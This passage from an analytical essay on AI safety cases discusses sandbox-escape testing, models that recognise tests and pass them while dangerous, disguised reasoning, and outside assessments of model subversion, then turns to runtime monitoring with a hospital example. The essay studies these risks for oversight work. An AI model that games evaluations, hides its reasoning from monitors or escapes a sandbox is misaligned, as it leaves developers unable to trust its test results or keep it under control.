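To support that figure with 95% confidence, the developer would need to see the sandbox block almost 880,000 attempts in a row. That number assumes the attempts are independent, which they are not when hundreds of agents share what they find.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines sandboxing with monitoring, alignment training and other protections, so that each layer can make up for failures in the others. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, which is a form of fault injection. The result depends on which attacks the models try, just as the Delta-4 results depended on which pins the experimenters forced to zero or one.

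A model that is good at finding gaps in a sandbox may also be good at finding gaps in a monitor, so an assessor shouldn't treat the two layers as independent.

### Why the failures are linked

A developer might test a model with many sets of tasks and treat each good result as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor gives a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes every set of tests. Most dangerous models have a 10% chance of passing each set by luck, but one in ten recognises tests and passes all of them.

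| Sets of tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous, if none can recognise tests | The same chance, if one dangerous model in ten can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.0025% | 2.4% |

After four sets, an assessor who ignores the possibility that a model recognises the tests understates the danger almost a thousandfold. In the last column, the third and fourth sets barely change the figure, and a hundred more would leave it at 2.4%. If three in ten dangerous models recognised tests, the figure would never fall below 7%.

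An error in the hospital's reference list likewise spoiled every test that relied on it, but someone could settle the matter by checking the list. Here the assessor needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. Records of real use can provide it, if somebody has monitored that use. Studying the model's internals can too, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has engaged the company Goodfire to study what its models compute during training. Methods for reading a model's internals have their own weaknesses, but a model doesn't automatically defeat them by giving the right answers in a test.

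Changes in how people use a model create a second kind of link, because one change can undermine several assumptions on the same day.

| Change | Assumptions that it affects |
|---|---|
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Full ability, since the tests measured the model without the tool; isolation, since there are more ways out |
| New users | Threat models, since there are new attackers and targets; full ability, since skilled users get more out of a model |
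| A new model version | Every assumption that rests on tests of the old one |
| Public release of the weights | Time to respond, since nobody can withdraw the model; full ability, since anyone can train it further |

Goemans and colleagues note that tools and further training can improve a model's performance dramatically, so a small entry in a list of changes may have a large effect. The organisation that depends on the safety case may not know about the change. Many applications use another company's model, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that the application's owner doesn't control updates to the model. The hospital could block any model whose file differed from the tested one, but only because it had the file. If it instead sent patients' records to a developer's service and got drafts back, it would have no file to compare and would have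 to assume that the developer was still running the tested version.

### What developers now publish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

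OpenAI's guidelines turn several hidden assumptions into things to check. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and have teams attack the sandboxes during training. Thezvi adds that the guidelines include written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a check that the list of remaining risks is complete. He thinks the list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

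A threshold for test recognition sets a limit on a measurement, but it doesn't give the probability that the assumption holds. Neither The Indian Express nor thezvi reports that the guidelines include such a probability. The 1.5% that Anthropic disclosed is how often a model tried to escape, not how likely the sandbox is to hold.

Anthropic had set a more ambitious standard in 2024, when it published sketches of safety cases for more capable models. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear, checkable argument that would ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound requires an estimate of the probability that the assumptions are wrong, and by the reasoning used earlier for reactors, that probability has to be smaller than the bound.

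The clearest published list of claims comes from an outside assessment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Over four months, a team of six from Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't bring it out.
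3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The fourth claim is a side-claim for the second and third. If nobody could detect the reasoning, a clean record in tests and in internal use would be much weaker evidence. The formula for evaluation awareness applies again, with 1 − *a* replaced by the share of attempts that monitors would detect. If they would detect half, the upper bound from a clean record doubles, and if they would detect none, the record gives no bound. So Apollo could make the assessment more informative by estimating that share, for example by planting attempts, as the hospital did with its pharmacists.

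OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR's report on Sol was subject to stricter terms that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

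### Should these cases contain numbers?

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative top claim, "no unacceptable cyber risk". They argue that nobody can yet reliably check a quantitative risk limit for these models, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist. They call their choice the most intellectually honest one available, but admit that people can disagree widely about what "unacceptable" means.

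Goemans and colleagues end the same paper by recommending probabilities for the individual claims. The template currently treats each claim as true once it has support, but they expect developers to be much surer of some claims than of others. The recommendation is compatible with using claims that contain no numbers, since an assessor can still be 70% sure of such a claim.

Barrett and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting those probabilities. For cars and aircraft, standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C specify how much work is enough for a given level of risk. No such standard exists for the most capable AI models, so developers must decide for themselves when to stop, and a confidence figure could help. It would also show the trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence in it, which words like "acceptable" obscure. For example, a developer can claim "no cyber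 risk" with little confidence, or "at most a 1% chance of damage above a billion dollars" with more.

Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster, who can attach 95% confidence to tomorrow's forecast if 19 in 20 of her past forecasts were right. Developers of general-purpose models have only a few years of past safety arguments to check, and those arguments were about much weaker models. Barrett and colleagues expect that the 99.3% confidence their calculation requires for each of seven components would be very hard to achieve, and they leave open whether anyone will find a practical way to reach such levels.

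David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, goes further and argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and people who have run dangerous systems before. A company can follow that advice without settling the argument about probabilities.

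The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because some assumptions are easier to measure than others. Developers can count escape attempts, plant misbehaviour to see how much of it a monitor catches, and estimate how often a model recognises a test, so it would be odd to report these results in words. But they have nothing to count when judging whether the threat models are complete, so any total that includes this assumption is partly opinion, however precise the other figures are.

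Whether she should state that opinion as a number depends on how readers will use it. An executive may quote "87%" without the reasoning behind it. But to give a number for each assumption, somebody at least has to write the assumption down. If OpenAI's testers had been required in June 2026 to estimate the probability that their test environments would stay sealed for the rest of the year, their estimate would probably have been too high, but a colleague could have asked them to explain it.

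## Can monitoring after deployment keep confidence justified?

An estimate can be revised after deployment. If someone monitors an assumption, they can notice when it fails and then restrict the system, switch it off or repair whatever went wrong. The assumption may then be good enough even if it fails occasionally and briefly.

### How often and for how long

Suppose an assumption breaks four times a year and each break lasts seven days. It is false for 28 days in 365, or 7.7% of the time, so its coverage is 92.3%. In general,

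share of time false = breaks per year × average length of a break in days ÷ 365.

A coverage of 99% allows only 3.65 days of breaks a year, so someone has to end each of the four breaks within about 0.9 days on average. If breaks still lasted seven days, there could be only about one every two years.

This kind of coverage measures the share of time an assumption holds, so it suits a claim about an average, such as the hospital's rate of harm over a year's orders, but not a claim that something never happens. If breaks occur at random, four a year on average, the chance of a year without any is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, however quickly someone repairs them. Fast repair therefore does little to support a claim that no AI agent ever escapes its test environment.

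A break lasts for the time it takes to notice it plus the time it takes to respond. On average, a break goes unnoticed for about 15 days with a monthly audit and half a day with a daily check. The daily check leaves about 10 hours for the response. The hospital can respond without making the assumption true again. Hiring more pharmacists may take weeks, but the hospital can turn off the drafting system in minutes, and after that no new drafts depend on the missing checks.

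Breaks that nobody notices matter more than slow responses. Suppose a monitor catches 19 breaks in 20 and staff end those within 0.9 days, but the twentieth lasts until an annual review, half a year on average. The average break is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 182.5 ≈ 10 days,

and the assumption is false 11% of the time, which is worse than four breaks of a week each. For 99% coverage, the monitor could miss at most 1 break in 200, even if staff ended all the others instantly.

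### From a measurement to a decision

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to monitor their safety cases in this way. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's main tool, the safety performance indicator, which compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim counts as false. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third part to the indicator, the exposure, which is the length of time or number of events the measurement covers.

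Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly often, are meant to warn developers before anyone gets hurt. The standard doesn't let developers rely on lagging indicators alone.

The hospital assumes that pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100. The approval log records only clicks, so the hospital might instead count the orders that a pharmacist signed without opening the patient's record. With 500 drafted orders a day, the 2% limit is 10, and the alarm goes off at the eleventh such order in a day. If pharmacists normally skip 1% of records, chance alone will set off the alarm about five times a year.

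A real alarm affects the side-claim that pharmacists check enough orders. It also raises doubts about the subclaim that they miss at most 1 danger in 10, because people who skip some records may be skimming the others. The subclaim that fewer than 1 draft in 100 is dangerous stands, since it concerns only the model. If *s* is the share of unchecked orders, and the two subclaims still hold, they support a harm rate below

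0.01 × [0.1 × (1 − *s*) + *s*].

This is 1.2 in 1,000 when *s* is 2%, 1.4 when it is 4% and 1.9 when it is 10%. (The original 1 in 1,000 required pharmacists to check every order.)

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) sets out rules for the remaining step, deciding how to respond. If the safeguards get worse but the estimated risk stays below the target, the operator can improve them or accept the risk. If the risk exceeds the target, the operator should stop and redesign. Suppose the hospital decided before launch to tolerate at most 1.5 harmful orders in 1,000. At 4% unchecked, it keeps the system on and finds another pharmacist. At 10%, it turns the system off. Self-driving cars allow more gradual responses. Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering speeds, shrinking the permitted area and, in the extreme, grounding the whole fleet.

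### Safety cases that expect to change

In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney says that people have unfairly criticised safety cases because they think "you get it approved and then forget about it". He wants safety cases to guide daily decisions. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a way to do this, with an example from aviation.

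Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor something measurable for each uncertainty, analyse how the data affect confidence, and respond. They write some of the responses in advance as rules that software can apply. For example, if air traffic is no longer below an assumed density, the software removes the part of the argument that relied on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software assigns an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence. Habli also shows pages from a Boeing 757 handbook beside the same pages with pilots' annotations, as an example of how far the documented system can differ from the one people operate.

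Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise the traditional view that a safety argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating once the system is operating. That is fair if the argument was that pharmacists would always check enough orders. It is less fair if the argument was that the hospital would notice when they didn't and turn the system off, because an alarm then triggers a response that the argument already includes, and nobody has to rewrite it.

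Other changes do require rewriting. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case forces many others that are hard to find in poorly structured documents. For example, if the hospital finds that its reference list of doses is wrong, it has to revisit every test that used the list. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic safety cases with modular ones, which divide the argument into connected parts.

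Cârlan and colleagues have extended the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports that they link claims to live measurements and propose a management system that partly automates revisions, which they demonstrate on a template about cyber risk. This should work better for claims about a model's abilities, which a new test score can update within minutes, than for the claim that the list of threats is complete, which no data feed can confirm.

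Practice lags behind theory. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". DNV's *AssuranceOps* observes that teams often update manually kept cases so sporadically that the cases no longer describe the system. DNV offers its own method as the remedy, so it has an interest in presenting this as a problem, but the problem is a familiar one with long documents kept up to date by hand.

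Restricting a system is easier than revising its safety case. Waymo's freeway pause in May 2026 and OpenAI's pause of its long-running model were both restrictions. OpenAI then also turned the failures into new tests. To revise a safety case, the developer would also have to state which claims had lost their support and what evidence restored it.

### How far should confidence fall?

Denney and Pai use illustrative numbers in an example of an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line. A safeguard should disengage the network if the markings are obscured. The safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so they put its reliability at 75% and set an indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

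To get more aircraft through, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. The safeguard now fails the original requirement 4 times in 10. Adding these results to the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of about half, although the official risk category is still "low". If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the approved level and above the target. All this may happen without a single accident. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for this pattern, in which people relax safeguards to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the margin of safety disappears unnoticed.

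The example illustrates drift, but 10 operations are too few to detect it reliably. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have a 47% chance of failing more than twice in 10 operations, and a 22% chance of failing at least four times. The update also gives the 32 old tests about three times the weight of the 10 new operations, although the tests used a stricter setting. If the new setting is the one that matters, the relevant figure is nearer 60%, with a lot of uncertainty.

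Alarm thresholds can drift too. Denney, Menzies and Pai suggest calculating the number of events to allow from the estimated rate. If an event happened in 2 of 100 missions, the limit for the next 100 is 2. If it then happens in 6, the new estimate is 8 in 200, and the limit for the following 100 doubles to 4 because the system did badly. Their fixed target for accident risk guards against this, so the operator needs to check the risk against that target as well as checking the individual alarms.

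Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want unfavorable runtime evidence to lower confidence immediately. Like Dempster-Shafer theory, subjective logic lets an assessor leave some belief undecided. After *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the remaining 2/(*r* + *s* + 2) is uncertainty. In their example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%.

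In use, the monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If five of the ten frames had violations, adding these results to the test results would lower belief only to 95.4%, because there were so many tests. Herd and Heinemann therefore add the counts and then move more belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations, while frames without violations restore belief slowly.

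This is a sensible way to run an alarm, since a violation may call for action within seconds, while a few frames without one are only weak evidence that the assumption holds. But as Herd and Heinemann acknowledge, the result departs from an ordinary Bayesian update. An assessor who treated it as a coverage and multiplied it by other probabilities would be mixing two different quantities. Herd and Heinemann have also tried the method only in simulation, where the software has the true position of every cone. They assume that successive groups of frames are independent, but in reality a cone hidden behind a lorry may stay hidden for many frames.

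### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Unlike counting failures, comparing inputs doesn't require a person or system to recognise a failure. The hospital can monitor the assumption that its patients resemble those in the tests by looking for differences between current patients and the test set that are too large to be due to chance.

Suppose 5% of the test orders were for patients with kidney disease, who often need different doses. A day's 500 orders should then include about 25 such orders, give or take 5. The hospital could raise an alarm at 40 or more in a day, or at 203 or more in a week. Either rule gives about one false alarm a year if the orders are independent. The table shows how long each rule takes on average to detect a change that begins at the start of a week.

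| Share of orders for kidney patients | Daily count | Weekly count |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 8% | 2 days | 7 days |
| Rises from 5% to 6% | 24 days | 10 days |

The daily count detects the large change sooner, while the weekly count is faster for the small one. The hospital could use both, but it would get about twice as many false alarms.

The more characteristics the hospital monitors, the more false alarms it gets. If it monitors 100, such as age, weight and each common drug, and each causes one false alarm a year, there will be one about every four days. To get back to one a year in total, the hospital would have to raise the daily limit for kidney patients from 40 to about 47, and it would then take a week instead of two days to notice a rise to 8%. If it keeps the limit at 40, the staff who investigate will soon expect the next alarm to be false as well. Repeated orders for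 the same patient cause even more false alarms, because they make the daily counts vary more than this calculation assumes.

A real change in the inputs may still be harmless. If 3% of drafts for kidney patients and 0.5% of other drafts are dangerous, an increase in kidney patients' share of drafts from 5% to 8% raises the overall rate of dangerous drafts from 0.63% to 0.70%. The subclaim that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are dangerous still holds. Drafts can also become dangerous without any change in the inputs. If doctors learn that a common dose is too high, the same patients with the same records now need different orders, and a comparison of inputs won't detect the change.

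### What a monitor can miss

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within its limits. For example, a pharmacist who opens every record without reading any would pass the hospital's check. They also stress that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator.

Some outcomes never get a label. If nobody connects a patient's kidney failure with a slightly excessive dose, the order will stay in the log as a success, however long the hospital waits.

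A broken assumption can also harm patients before anyone corrects it. With 500 orders a day, 1 in 100 of them dangerous and nobody checking, five patients a day would be harmed instead of one every two days. If there are four breaks a year, ending each within 0.9 days keeps coverage at 99%, but four or five patients are harmed each time. Someone who approves the system because of its monitoring should know how many patients each break would harm, as well as the coverage percentage.

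The monitor may also share an assumption with the system it checks. If both take their maximum doses from the same reference list, an error in the list produces bad drafts that the monitor doesn't flag.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the SPIs work. One detects losses that occurred without any earlier warning from lower in the safety case. Another detects new violations that arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones, a sign that the organisation can't keep up. A third detects violations that continue after a supposed fix. The second and third can give a useful warning, but the first detects a problem only after a loss. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated any of the three in practice.

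Monitors that work in different ways can catch some of the problems the others miss. The hospital could plant dangerous drafts, ask nurses to report odd orders, and have a doctor check a random sample of drafts against the patients themselves. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the hospital could send it the same 100 invented patient records every night and compare the drafts, which might reveal an unannounced update. A staffing crisis could still affect the nurses' reports and the doctor's review at the same time.

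### Starting small and letting permission expire

The other way to limit the damage from a false assumption is to expose fewer people to it. DNV lists canary deployment, in which a new version first goes to a small share of users, among the practices many machine-learning teams already use. The hospital could begin with 25 orders a day on one ward and expand to 500 if the indicators stay within their limits.

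Staged release doesn't prevent the first harm from a hidden fault, but it can reduce the harm that follows, and it helps most when failures take a long time to recognise. Suppose a fault harms one patient per 10,000 orders. The first harm comes after 10,000 orders on average, whether that takes 20 days at full scale or 400 days on one ward. If doctors then need 30 days to recognise the harm, the full system processes another 15,000 orders in that time and harms one or two more patients. The one-ward trial processes 750, with only about a 7% chance of harming anyone else.

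The stages also have to include the conditions that matter. A year of good results on a general ward is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the emergency department. If the hospital expands from the easiest ward to the hardest, each stage needs its own limits and evidence.

Evidence also becomes outdated without new observations. Herd and Heinemann suggest letting uncertainty grow with time if no new observations arrive, though they leave the details to future work. One simple way to do this is to give old observations less weight. Suppose the hospital has no daily indicator and relies on its audit of 150 orders, which found that a pharmacist had checked every order. That audit put the rate of skipped checks below 2%. If its weight halves every six months, it counts as 75 orders after six months and about 38 after a year, and the bound rises to 3.9% and then 7.7%.

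The hospital's limit of 1.5 harmful orders in 1,000 corresponds to 5.6% of orders going unchecked. The bound passes that level after about nine months, and permission to use the system then lapses unless somebody repeats the audit. The permission could instead narrow in steps, first to the general wards and then to drugs for which a wrong dose does little harm. The six-month half-life is a judgement, and a hospital with high staff turnover should choose a shorter one. With any half-life, a manager who wants to keep the drafting system has to pay for a new audit, which a permanent approval would not require.
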